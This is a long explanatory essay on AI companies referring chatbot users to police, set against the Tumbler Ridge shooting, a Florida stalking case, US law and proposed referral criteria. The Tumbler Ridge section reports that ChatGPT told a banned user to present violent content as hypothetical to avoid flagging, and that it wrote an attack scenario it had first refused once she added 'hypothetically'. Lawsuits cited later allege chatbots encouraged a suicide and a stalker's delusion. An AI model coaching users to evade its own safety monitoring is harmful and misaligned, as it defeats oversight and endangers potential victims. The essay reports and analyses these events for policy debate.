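# Harms to users wrongly reported to the police by AI companies and AI systems

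## How a conversation with a chatbot reaches the police

AI companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, use software to scan what people write to their chatbots. If a company concludes that a user may be about to hurt somebody, it can tell the police without a police request. This is called proactive referral, or referral for short. It is meant to prevent violence, but it can also bring the police to people who were never going to hurt anyone. These people may face an armed visit, arrest, detention for psychiatric assessment, or the loss of a job or immigration status.

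Nobody outside the companies knows how often this happens. The companies have published almost nothing about what follows their referrals, so much of the evidence on the harms comes from similar older systems, such as police welfare checks. The direct evidence is limited to some company notices, one count and a few news stories.

In a typical case from late September 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. According to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic reported the chat and deputies arrested her at home. She now faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).

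### What counts as a referral

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al., 2026), a study of the public policies of six US companies, gives the most careful definition of a referral so far. In a referral, a company gives a state authority information from a private conversation between a user and an AI, without having been asked for it. The definition excludes reports that begin with a public post or a tip from another user, because someone other than the company's automated systems had already read the words. It also excludes alerts to a parent or a contact chosen by the user, because those mostly lead to care, whereas a message to the police can open an investigation.

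Police also get data from AI companies in other ways, which news coverage can fail to distinguish. The most familiar is the warrant. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) promises to disclose the content of conversations only in response to a valid warrant or its equivalent, except in emergencies, when an officer must describe the danger and explain why there is no time for legal process. In both cases the company is responding to a state that already suspects someone, whereas a referral begins with suspicion inside the company. The difference matters to users because OpenAI promises to notify them of government demands, except in emergencies or when the law forbids it, but Cheon and colleagues found no company that promises to tell a user about a referral.

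US law requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material once they become aware of it, whether or not any harm is imminent. The reports go first to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for January to June 2026, compared with 146 government requests for content and 28 emergency requests.

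Finally, an AI agent (a model that can send emails or use websites) might contact the authorities without an employee deciding to do so. That is a separate problem, and "referral" here always means a decision by the company.

### The five stages

Cheon and colleagues divide the path from chat to courtroom into the stages of conversation, detection, review, referral and subsequent use. They designed the scheme to identify where a flow of private information needs a new justification. It is equally useful for identifying who sees what at each stage and what information has been lost by then.

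When a user talks to a chatbot, no other person is present, but the company keeps a copy of the conversation. That copy lacks some context from the start. A friend who hears "I'm going to kill my boss" can hear the tone and probably knows that the speaker says it often. The stored text includes neither the tone nor that history, and it does not establish who was typing.

The next step is detection, which is done entirely by software. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists tools including classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with the digital fingerprints of known material. These tools flag accounts or conversations. OpenAI concedes that they can pick up a sign of concern but miss the intent behind it, which is why it has people review the flags. A harmless conversation that gets flagged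 is a false positive. OpenAI also says that some risks only become visible as a pattern over many messages. That seems right, but a novelist who spends three months on a murder plot will also produce a pattern.

At the review stage, a staff member reads the flagged exchange. OpenAI's reviewers look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, and they can dismiss the case, ban the account or escalate. In the Florida case, too, Anthropic staff reviewed the messages before the company contacted the authorities. This stage is the best chance to consider the context of a message. A reviewer can see that a threat belongs to a character in a story if the account contains the story. But everything the reviewer knows comes from the account. OpenAI does not describe phoning the user or asking a relative whether there is anything to worry about.

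The police then receive a referral containing all or part of the conversation, along with account information. There is evidence that context is lost at this stage. In spring 2026 OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI over messages about raping and killing his former girlfriend. Federal agents gave two months of his chats to the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office. According to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of USA Today's reporting, the file contained only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The deputy who read it concluded that it showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting.

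Something similar may have happened in Brazil. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the case of a 36-year-old farmer whom the authorities accuse of using ChatGPT for about two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his queries but none of the chatbot's answers.

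A user's intent is hard to judge from only one side of a conversation. Suppose ChatGPT had asked what the character does next, and the user replied "I wait in the car park with the gun". Without the question, the reply reads as a plan. Cheon and colleagues want companies to send the police only the relevant excerpts and the necessary identifying details. This protects the user's privacy, but every cut also removes something that might have explained the words. Passing the information through intermediaries adds to the problem. In the Brazilian case it went from OpenAI to the FBI and then to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, so the officials who acted on it were several steps removed from anyone who had seen the whole account.

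In the last stage, subsequent use, prosecutors and courts use the conversation as evidence. The purpose is now to punish someone rather than to prevent harm, and Cheon and colleagues treat this change as a new flow of information that needs its own justification. Prosecutors read the conversation for words that fit an offence, rather than for signs that the user is about to hurt somebody, as reviewers do.

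### What US law permits

The Stored Communications Act, a US statute from 1986, generally forbids providers of services such as email from disclosing the content of their customers' communications. The most relevant exception here is the emergency disclosure exception, 18 U.S.C. 2702(b)(8). According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, a provider may give communications to a governmental entity in an emergency that cannot wait. The provider must believe in good faith that there is a "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person".

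The exception lets a company that honestly believes somebody may die or suffer serious injury give the authorities communications related to the emergency without a warrant. The belief need not turn out to be true, so a company that reports a harmless person in good faith stays within the exception. The exception doesn't require a company to report a threat it reads. "Any person" includes the user, so the exception would also let a company report suicidal users to the police, and a company that declines to do so is following its own policy.

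The 2010 edition of the US Code also has separate exceptions for reports to NCMEC and for content that a provider came across inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime.

Whether any of this covers chatbots is unsettled. The statute regulates services that carry messages between people and services that store or process data for customers, and a service that lets users talk to the company's own model does not fit neatly into either group. Cheon and colleagues use the emergency exception as a benchmark and leave the question open. If the Act did not apply, users would probably be worse off, because the general ban would fall away along with its emergency exception. Only the company's own privacy policy and any other law that applies would remain.

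### OpenAI's published practice

OpenAI has described its practice in more detail than its competitors have, and its description has changed. It first disclosed the practice on 26 August 2025 in *Helping people when they need it most*, a long post about how ChatGPT treats people in distress. According to the post, the company sent the conversations of users who were planning to harm others to a small team that could ban accounts. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, the company "may refer it to law enforcement". It was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

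Many readers had not known that anyone was looking at conversations, and Al-Sibai described an angry public reaction in Futurism. The notice also left some basic questions unanswered. The German outlet heise online asked OpenAI whether it scanned every conversation, including those of paying customers who had opted out of training, but had received no answer when it published *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. The article also raises the question of which police OpenAI would tell, those where the user lives or those where the company has its headquarters. The Brazilian case suggests that reports about at least some users abroad go through US authorities, since OpenAI told the FBI, which then told Brazilian authorities.

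OpenAI published the second notice on 28 April 2026, after a mass shooting in Canada by a user whose account it had closed without telling the police. The company had previously written that it "may refer" cases to the police, but now wrote that it does tell them if a chat points to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It also described an additional step between review and referral, a deeper investigation that uses "structured criteria", with mental health and behavioural experts helping on difficult cases. OpenAI has not published those criteria. The notice does not mention self-harm referrals to the police, and Cheon and colleagues treat the 2025 exclusion as still in force.

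The change that probably matters most for harmless users is that OpenAI now calls its referral criteria flexible, because a user may pose a risk without explicitly discussing the target, means or timing of an attack. This is reasonable, since people planning violence may not tell a chatbot these details. But the same details best distinguish a plan from an outburst. Without them, a reviewer has to infer the danger from other evidence and is more likely to be wrong. OpenAI's threshold for referral still requires the harm to be imminent, but it is not clear how a reviewer can establish this when the user has given no indication of timing.

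The only count of referrals to law enforcement came in a post of 30 October 2026, listed on OpenAI's *Safety* news page as "Community safety report and new protections for teens". OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or more than two a day. Governments had sent it 28 emergency requests in the first half of the year. The periods differ, but OpenAI now appears to approach the authorities about emergencies far more often than they approach it.

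The company added that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it gave no outcomes. As Rijo points out, the post does not break the figure down by country or agency, give the number of arrests or charges, or include an earlier quarter's figure or a total number of users for comparison. To support its claim, OpenAI linked to two news reports, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The Brazilian case is an odd choice because the man disputes the accusation and the referral cannot be one of the third quarter's 200. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son, so his detention began around 20 June, before the quarter started.

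OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, as Constantin (2026) also reported in *ChatGPT teen safety*. The first report will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI has promised to include "relevant data" and anonymised examples, but Rijo found no list of the metrics it will publish, so it is unclear whether the report will show how many referred users turned out to be harmless. OpenAI's later safety announcements deal with other subjects. The most recent, *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, dates from 16 November and concerns mandatory reporting.

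### Who counts as wrongly reported

A user is wrongly reported if a company refers them to the police as a danger to others when they are not one. This definition depends only on whether the user is dangerous, since a person can write something vile, and perhaps even criminal, without being a threat to anyone.

Fiction and role-play are the clearest case of harmless text that can look like a threat. OpenAI acknowledges that people talk to ChatGPT about violence in fictional, historical, political and personal contexts, and a first-person thriller contains many sentences that would look incriminating in a police file. Jokes are misread for a different reason. They depend on the listener knowing that the speaker is joking, and often nothing in the text shows this.

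Venting is harder to judge because the anger is real. Cheon and colleagues would not refer a user to the police for writing "I want to kill them" in a rage, with no sign of means, timing or preparation. They would at most point that user to counselling. They would allow a referral for a user who writes that they have bought a gun for an attack, even without giving a date or place, if a human reviewer confirms that the user intends the attack and could realistically carry it out. Most people would agree with both judgements. It is harder to decide about a user between these two cases, who is furious, names a real person and owns a gun for other reasons.

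Some users are in distress but pose no danger to others. A suicidal user may mention weapons, and a user with unwanted violent thoughts may describe them in detail because they are horrifying. Distress and danger to others can also overlap. If a user writes of harming their family and then themselves, Cheon and colleagues would assess the two risks separately, send the police only the part about the family, and direct the rest to crisis support.

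The last kind is a shared or hijacked account. The messages may be a real threat, but the account holder did not write them. Careful reading helps with the other kinds but may not help here, and it can make the reviewer more certain about the wrong person. OpenAI knows that accounts get taken over, since its policy on government requests mentions a compromised account as a reason to withhold notice from the user. Its April notice does not explain how reviewers check who was typing.

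### What an arrest proves, and the cases so far

Whether a referral leads to an arrest does not show whether the referral was justified. Police in the United States can arrest on probable cause, which is well short of proof, and the referred conversation may itself provide that cause. In the Claude case, the woman is charged with making written threats. The alleged messages are the alleged offence, so a prosecutor could pursue the charge without showing that she had a gun or intended to use one. The charge might also fail for a reason unrelated to danger. Cheon and colleagues note that some threat statutes presuppose that another person received the threat or could have seen it, and whether text typed to an AI qualifies is an open legal question.

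A police visit without an arrest is just as ambiguous, because the outcome looks the same whether the police prevented an attack or none was coming. The user may have been harmless, may have been dangerous but not yet have committed a crime, or may have dropped a plan because officers came to the door.

Evidence from outside the chat helps show whether a referral was right, and the case of the Florida man has some. His former girlfriend told deputies that he had been erratic, jealous and controlling. She had saved screenshots of the harassing and threatening messages he kept sending her from different numbers. Colton (2026) reported locally, in *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*, that he pleaded guilty in August 2026. According to 凤凰网, the plea covered three felonies, including aggravated stalking, and he received eight years of probation and no prison term. The referral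 led police to a woman who was being stalked, which is a good reason to think it was right.

Even in this case, the conversation may have been unreliable. 박 (2026) reported on a Korean news site, in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, that the man had told ChatGPT he had bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, but that his lawyer later said he owned no guns. If the lawyer is correct, one of the most alarming statements in the file was untrue, and the case was solid because of the woman's own evidence. A wrongly reported user would have the same kind of file, but without evidence to corroborate it.

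A news search found no documented case in which an AI company referred a user to the police and the police or a court then showed that the user was harmless. The Brazilian farmer comes closest, but his case is still disputed. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no such users exist, because reporters usually learn of a referral from an arrest or a court file, and a person whom officers visit and then leave alone generates neither. That person may not know that a chatbot company prompted the visit, and someone who does know has little reason to tell a newspaper. The press has described only a few referred users in any detail, while one company made more than 200 referrals in a single quarter. The published record does not show whether most of the other referred users were dangerous or many were harmless.

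## The case for reporting sooner

People who want AI companies to report users sooner rely mainly on cases in which a company did not alert the police and people died. They argue that after a company reports a harmless user, the police can apologise, prosecutors can drop the case and a court may award damages, but nobody can compensate the dead if it fails to report a killer. They conclude that a company should accept a fair number of mistaken reports to prevent one massacre.

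Supporters of earlier reporting see a referral as a tip that the police will check. Officers can find out whether the user has a record or a gun licence, talk to the family, and drop the matter if they find no cause for concern. A reviewer at OpenAI can do none of this, so supporters see little sense in requiring the reviewer to be nearly certain before telling the police.

Another reason to report sooner is that the company may already know about the threat. *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*, an essay on the site of VOX-Pol, a research network that studies online extremism, explains that someone who has special knowledge of a serious threat and can do something about it may have a legal duty to act, if only by warning the authorities or the victim. A company that bans a user over violent messages has read them and found them alarming, so it would be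 hard to explain to a victim's parents why it didn't report the user.

Some politicians add that companies should not decide when to report. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said that "these companies cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", according to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said after a meeting with OpenAI that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

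The most persuasive part of the case for reporting sooner is the comparison between reporting a harmless user and failing to report an attacker, but it assumes that the harm to the harmless user can be repaired. That is probably true if officers only have a short conversation on the doorstep, but not if they shoot someone. The comparison also depends on how many harmless people a company would report for each attacker it stopped, and people who make the argument rarely give a number.

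### Tumbler Ridge

Eby and Solomon were responding to a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of the teenager who later carried out the shooting. Staff reviewed the account to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not report her.

The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI staff had disagreed about whether to alert the police, but accounts of the disagreement vary. According to BetaKit, employees discussed alerting the Canadian police and decided against it. Vennavally-Rao (2026) writes in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that some safety staff wanted the police to know. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI, alleging that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that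 the company's leadership did not act on the warning, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). The three accounts do little to corroborate one another because they all draw on the Journal's reporting, although the province also cites whistleblowers.

In a letter to Solomon on 26 February 2026, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that, based on what staff could see at the time, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the referral threshold (O'Leary, 2026). So the company agrees that it considered a referral and rejected it, and the dispute is about who wanted one and how strongly.

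On 10 February 2026, about eight months after the ban, the user, then 18, shot and killed her mother and her 11-year-old stepbrother at home. She then went to her former school, where she killed an educational assistant and five students, and then herself.

After the police released her name, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning banned users had missed. Mark Follman, a journalist at the US magazine Mother Jones, read large parts of her chat history and published an article about it in September 2026. Vennavally-Rao reports that Follman found she had told ChatGPT about the ban. The chatbot explained why OpenAI had flagged the first account and advised her to present violent content as fictional or hypothetical to avoid being flagged again.

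The advice seems to have worked on ChatGPT, which refused to write a scenario about a shotgun attack on a college campus, then wrote it when she added the word "hypothetically". Her last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about what time of the school day shootings happen. OpenAI has declined to answer Follman's questions, including whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

This makes it harder to protect people who write fiction. Reviewers who assume violent writing is fiction when they are unsure would have been more likely to clear the second account. If they stop assuming this because of Tumbler Ridge, they will refer more novelists to the police.

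### How OpenAI loosened its threshold

O'Leary's letter gives the most exact public description of the change. In June 2025 the reviewers looked for "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI then refined its criteria with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. The new, flexible criteria no longer depend on a stated target, means or timing, and they cover cases where there "may be potential risk of imminent violence". O'Leary added that under the new protocol OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

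The important change is from planning to risk. A reviewer can look for a plan in the text but has to estimate a risk, and "potential risk", read literally, is a very low bar. Elsewhere the letter keeps the stricter phrase "imminent and credible risk" for the point at which a conversation merits referral. It is not clear which phrase decides a borderline case.

O'Leary wrote that the work with the experts began "several months ago". If the new criteria also date from then, OpenAI relaxed its threshold before the shooting, when it already had the banned account in its records. The letter does not mention any review of earlier bans under the new criteria. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect and did not get an answer.

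Nobody outside OpenAI can test the claim that it would refer the same account today, because the company has published neither the criteria nor the chats. The people making the claim also know what the user went on to do. A fairer test would give reviewers the June 2025 account and a few hundred similar ones whose owners never hurt anybody, then count how many they referred.

In the letter, OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, get better at catching banned users who return, and periodically reassess the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. Changing those thresholds could affect harmless users as much as the new referral criteria do. If the software flags more conversations, staff read more of them, and more people are exposed to a reviewer's mistake.

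### What a referral could have added

Eby said the shooting "could have been prevented". Whether a referral would have prevented it depends on what the police, who already knew the attacker well, would have learned from the referral.

In the days after the attack, Dwayne McDonald, who commands the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) in British Columbia, told reporters that officers had gone to the shooter's home several times over the years because of concerns about her mental health (Global News, *Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). He said they had detained her more than once for assessment under the province's Mental Health Act, and that she had sometimes gone to hospital. Police had seized guns from the home a couple of years before the shooting but returned them after a successful court petition.

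Canadian police already had the power to take guns away again. Under section 117.04 of the Criminal Code, officers can seize a person's guns, even without a warrant, if they have reasonable grounds to think that the person's possession of them endangers that person or others. A judge can then forbid the person to possess guns for up to five years. Since 2023, anyone, including a relative, can ask a court for an emergency order.

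A referral in June 2025 could have helped here. The earlier visits were about her mental health, and OpenAI's file would have shown the police that she was writing about gun violence. Together with the previous seizure, that might have given officers grounds for another search or persuaded a judge to impose a ban. A five-year ban imposed that summer would still have been in force the following February.

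The guns are the main reason for doubt. McDonald said the police had never before seized the shotgun they believe she used at home or the main gun they believe she used at the school. The shotgun was unregistered, and the police did not know where the other gun came from. If she got that gun after June, a search that summer would not have found it. Bronskill (2026), in *RCMP boss Duheme says it's still too soon to release details*, reported on 28 September that the RCMP was still withholding information about the firearms because the investigation was active. Until it releases that information, nobody can say whether officers acting on a referral would have found anything.

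It is also possible that the police force that would have received the chat messages already had enough information and handled it badly. In CKPG Today's *A warning unheeded* (2026), Chad Zummack, a retired RCMP officer who specialised in firearms cases, says better training in firearm enforcement could have prevented the deaths. That is one man's opinion, but it fits the record of repeated visits and returned guns.

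A referral in June 2025 would have had some chance of preventing the attack, but the public evidence does not support a stronger claim. A referral based on the second account would probably have had a better chance, because it would have come later and the content was more disturbing than the public had known. If OpenAI had made the referral in June and officers had visited, found no guns and left, she would have looked just like a wrongly reported user for the next eight months.

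### The Florida murder-plan case

OpenAI's referral of the Florida man to the FBI in May 2026 is the best evidence for reporting sooner, because it led the police to a real victim.

Most of the alarming details are allegations from the police documents. CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* (2026) reports that, according to the arrest warrant, he said he would kill the woman before the end of the month and would kill her whole family. The warrant also describes a plan for a murder-suicide and alleges that he was tracking her schedule. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) cites the police affidavit's allegation that he planned to wait by her car until she came back from volleyball practice and shoot her.

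On 13 August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking and, according to Colton, to making written threats of death or injury and unlawfully using a communication device. The judge withheld adjudication, which in Florida means that the court accepted the plea without entering a formal conviction, although some news reports refer to a conviction. The sentence includes two years with a GPS ankle monitor, a programme for men who abuse their partners, and bans on having weapons and on contacting the woman. Nobody charged him with attempted murder, and his lawyer denied that he owned any guns. The plea therefore establishes that he stalked and threatened her, but does not establish whether he would have killed her.

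The police response to the tip supports the claim that police can tell a strong tip from a weak one. Waldvogel and De Vynck report that local officers used the information from the FBI to identify the woman, and then learned of the harassing texts, one of which read "Cant wait to smell you". Detectives compared the texts with the chats and found that the texts matched details unique to him. OpenAI's reviewers could not have made that comparison, because the texts were on her phone.

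This is only one case, though, and it became public because it ended in an arrest. If Zummack is right, the police misjudged who was dangerous at Tumbler Ridge. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, told BetaKit that the police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what passes through services like ChatGPT, including messages from people with mental health problems. Even in the Florida case, the man posted bail of $100,000 and reportedly lost his job at an investment bank before his plea, 박 writes. A man who had made everything up would have faced the same consequences until someone established that he had.

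### The duty of therapists, and a version for AI companies

Supporters of earlier reporting often point out that therapists already have a similar duty. It comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a case about a psychiatric outpatient, Prosenjit Poddar, who told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) recounts that the doctors decided Poddar needed confinement and notified the campus police, but officers found him rational, made him promise to stay away from her, and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her.

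Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a reasonably identifiable person if they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. Under California's current statute, a therapist can meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. By Lior's count, 29 states impose a mandatory duty to warn or protect, 17 more allow therapists to disclose threats without requiring it, and four have no such rule. Some evidence suggests that such duties can backfire.

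The case is awkward to cite in favour of telling the police, because the doctors did tell the police but failed to warn the woman.

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that courts should nevertheless extend a limited form of the duty to AI companies. It would apply when a company's classifiers have flagged a conversation as dangerous, and would not require the company to search through everything its users write. She considers the OpenAI case relatively straightforward because people had also reviewed the content. A court would decide whether the company acted reasonably on warning signs it already had. That is an ordinary negligence question, and it avoids the harder question of whether a chatbot is a defective product.

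She also thinks that confidentiality is less of an obstacle for AI companies than for therapists, who break a professional promise when they warn someone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that conversations with chatbots deserve the kind of legal protection given to talks with a doctor or lawyer. But therapy is an imperfect model for that protection. Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026) reports the law professor Ryan Calo's observation that a therapist's confidentiality does not necessarily cover pending harm.

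Lior would keep the duty narrow for several reasons. Even trained therapists struggle to predict violence, and a company's moderators have less expertise. With so many users and so much violent talk online, she expects a substantial number of false positives. A broad duty might encourage companies to watch their users more closely. It might also encourage them to stop looking so they can say they knew of nothing to act on, although she thinks courts would reject that excuse.

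Another problem is whom the duty would protect. Poddar named his victim. The VOX-Pol essay, which also appeared in Fortune (2026), points out that violent language in AI conversations is often diffuse and has no identifiable target. The Florida case involved a particular woman whom the police could find. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI has not published the messages from the first account, and public reports describe general talk of gun violence. If the user named nobody in those messages, the original Tarasoff duty might not have applied to the case that made people want to extend it. A duty wide enough to cover that account could not require an identifiable victim, so it would also cover many more harmless users.

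The duty could also widen to cover self-harm. Lior discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, a suit by a father who alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to kill himself. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the son's account 38 times in five weeks without restricting it. Lior suggests that a company in that position might have to limit access or alert the authorities. Alerting the authorities would go against OpenAI's stated practice of not referring self-harm cases to the police.

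### Lawsuits and proposed laws

Several plaintiffs are asking courts for something like Lior's duty. British Columbia sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province wants damages for its costs after the shooting, including rebuilding the school, and an order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. More than 30 victims' families and survivors had already sued in a California federal court, Tech Times UK reports. Altman has apologised for not contacting the police, but his apology does not settle whether OpenAI had a legal duty to do so.

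Human review can fail a dangerous user's victims as well as harmless users, if the allegations in one lawsuit are accurate. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She says a human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and the names of people he was targeting. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports her further claim that OpenAI called her abuse report "extremely serious and troubling" and then took no action. The authorities later charged the man with communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that on 13 April 2026 a California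 judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May. The order did not decide whether OpenAI should have warned anyone.

News coverage sometimes groups these cases with Florida's suit against OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) accuses the company of deceiving the public and concealing the risks of ChatGPT, and failure to report a user is not the suit's central claim.

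Lawsuits over failures to report may lead AI companies to lower their threshold for referring users to the police, even before a court rules on any of the suits. A company that doesn't report a user who goes on to kill now faces claims from dozens of families and a provincial government, while one that reports a harmless user in good faith has considerable legal protection. A cautious company lawyer would therefore advise reporting more often.

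Legislation has moved more slowly. Canada's private-sector privacy law does not require companies to report troubling behaviour to the police. In February 2026 Eby called for a national standard with a minimum reporting threshold, and Sean Fraser, the justice minister, threatened to change the law if OpenAI did not change its practice quickly. Solomon said that several AI safety bills were coming, including an update to the privacy law, but he gave no date for that update and did not commit to a reporting duty. A news search found no later bill in Canada or in a US state that would require AI companies to report threats of violence, though the press can easily miss a state bill.

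Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that rushing to mandate reporting carries significant risks. He wants companies to disclose their standards first, and sees a case for legislation if they refuse or if those standards fail to meet Canadians' needs.

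## The case for reporting only under strict conditions

Other people accept that AI companies will sometimes have to report a user to the police, but want this to be rare and want users to be able to read the conditions beforehand. In their view, a conversation with a chatbot is private, and a company that passes one to the state has to justify it. Cheon and colleagues have developed this position in the most detail. New York University's Center on Tech Policy has proposed something similar in *Between 988 and 911*, a report named after the US crisis line and emergency number. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of the report, companies would refer only credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence, after a person had reviewed them. They would also have to publish an escalation policy and follow it.

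The disagreement with supporters of earlier reporting is mostly about doubtful cases, which they would pass to the police, who can investigate. Cheon and colleagues would keep these cases inside the company, which can warn the user, restrict the account or suggest counselling.

### Why the company has to justify a referral

Cheon and colleagues start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. People share information in a particular context, such as a doctor's surgery, and each context has norms about where the information may go. A flow of information violates privacy if it breaks those norms, even if the information never becomes public. Five things define a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the condition under which it moves, such as confidentiality or consent. Changing any of these creates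 a new flow, which needs its own justification.

Conversations with chatbots don't have settled norms yet, so Cheon and colleagues choose a starting rule that companies may use conversations only to respond to the user, and any other use needs a justification. They acknowledge that this is a value judgement, not a finding about what users expect. They defend it on the grounds that people confide in chatbots and that the companies have far more information and power than their users. They accept scanning and review to prevent abuse, provided that the company discloses the scope and standards. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as closer to a public forum could reject the starting rule, and much of the rest of their argument depends on it.

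Cheon and colleagues base their exceptions on the rules for therapy and for private communications such as email. The comparison with therapy is weaker. KevinMD's *The urgent need for AI mental health regulation after Tumbler Ridge* (2026) points out that a clinician who decides whether to report a patient also has duties to protect privacy, act in the patient's interest and obtain informed consent. A chatbot has none of these duties, so copying only the reporting rule would expose users to the risk of being reported without those protections. Cheon and colleagues try to compensate by adding conditions that the therapy rules lack, including human review of every case.

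### The eight criteria

Cheon and colleagues classify each condition as required, presumptive or recommended. A referral that fails a required condition cannot be justified. A referral can fail a presumptive condition only under a narrow exception that the company has published in advance. A recommended condition gives users more protection, but a referral can be justified without it.

| Criterion | Question | Strength |
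|---|---|---|
| Severity | Is there a risk of serious harm to life or physical safety? | Required |
| Imminence | Is the harm about to happen? | Presumptive |
| Identifiable target | Is it apparent which person, place or group is at risk? | Presumptive |
| Judgement | Does a person review the case, on facts in the conversation, and has the company published the factors that decide it? | Required |
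| Recipient | Do the police hear only about risks to others, and not about self-harm? | Recommended |
| Minimal information | Does the company disclose what types of information it sends, and send only what is necessary? | Required |
| Later use | Does the state separately control the use of the conversation to punish the user for it? | Recommended, for the state |
| Notice | Does the company publish its criteria and procedures, and tell the user about the referral once the danger has passed? | Required beforehand, recommended afterwards |

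Each condition is either required or presumptive, based on a comparison of three sets of US rules that let someone break a confidence to prevent harm: the health privacy law HIPAA, the emergency disclosure exception, and California's rules for psychotherapists. All three apply only when the threatened harm is serious and the judgement is based on facts or good faith, so these conditions are required, and a threat to property alone is never enough. Only California's rules require an identifiable victim, so that condition is presumptive.

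Existing law does not dictate two of Cheon and colleagues' choices, though both seem good. All three sets of rules require imminence or urgency in some form, but Cheon and colleagues make imminence a presumptive requirement, because an absolute one would miss a user who is plainly preparing an attack but hasn't mentioned a date. None of the three requires human review, but Cheon and colleagues do, because software makes mistakes, an arrest is hard to undo, and somebody should be responsible for the decision.

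HIPAA would allow a clinician to report self-harm cases to the police, so the recommendation not to report them is also their own. They argue that suicide is not a crime in most jurisdictions and that fear of forced intervention leads people to hide suicidal thoughts.

They propose a gateway for the later use of referred conversations, modelled on US rules for the treatment records of people with drug or alcohol problems. Nobody may use those records against the patient in criminal proceedings without the patient's consent or a court order. Similarly, a judge would have to approve the use of a referred conversation to punish the user for the conversation itself. The judge could ask whether the referral was justified and whether the user had done anything beyond typing. Prosecutors could still use the conversation as evidence of other crimes under the ordinary rules. The gateway would matter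 to the woman in the Florida Claude case because her alleged offence consists entirely of the messages.

Cheon and colleagues recommend, but don't require, telling users about a referral afterwards, because none of the rules they compared requires it. Under HIPAA, patients can only ask for a list of disclosures. Notice could also defeat the purpose of a referral if it came while the user was still dangerous. But notice may be the most valuable safeguard for wrongly reported users, since people can't dispute a referral they don't know about. Cheon and colleagues probably rate it too low because they give so much weight to what existing rules require.

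### Working through the boundary cases

If a company reports only imminent threats against a specific target, it does not refer a user who writes "I want to kill them" in a rage. It also does not refer users for writing fiction or role-playing.

Suppose a user writes that they have a knife and will use it to hurt a particular person tonight. The threatened harm is serious and imminent, and the target is known. If a reviewer judges the threat credible in context, the company should tell the police, but should send only the threat and the identifying details they need.

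A user who has bought a gun for an attack but set no date or place is a hard case. The ordinary rule would not allow a report to the police, because it requires both an imminent attack and a specific target. A narrow exception allows one if the conversation concretely shows means and preparations, a reviewer confirms that the attack is intended and realistic, and the company published the exception beforehand. Buying a gun is not enough by itself, because the user has to connect it to an attack.

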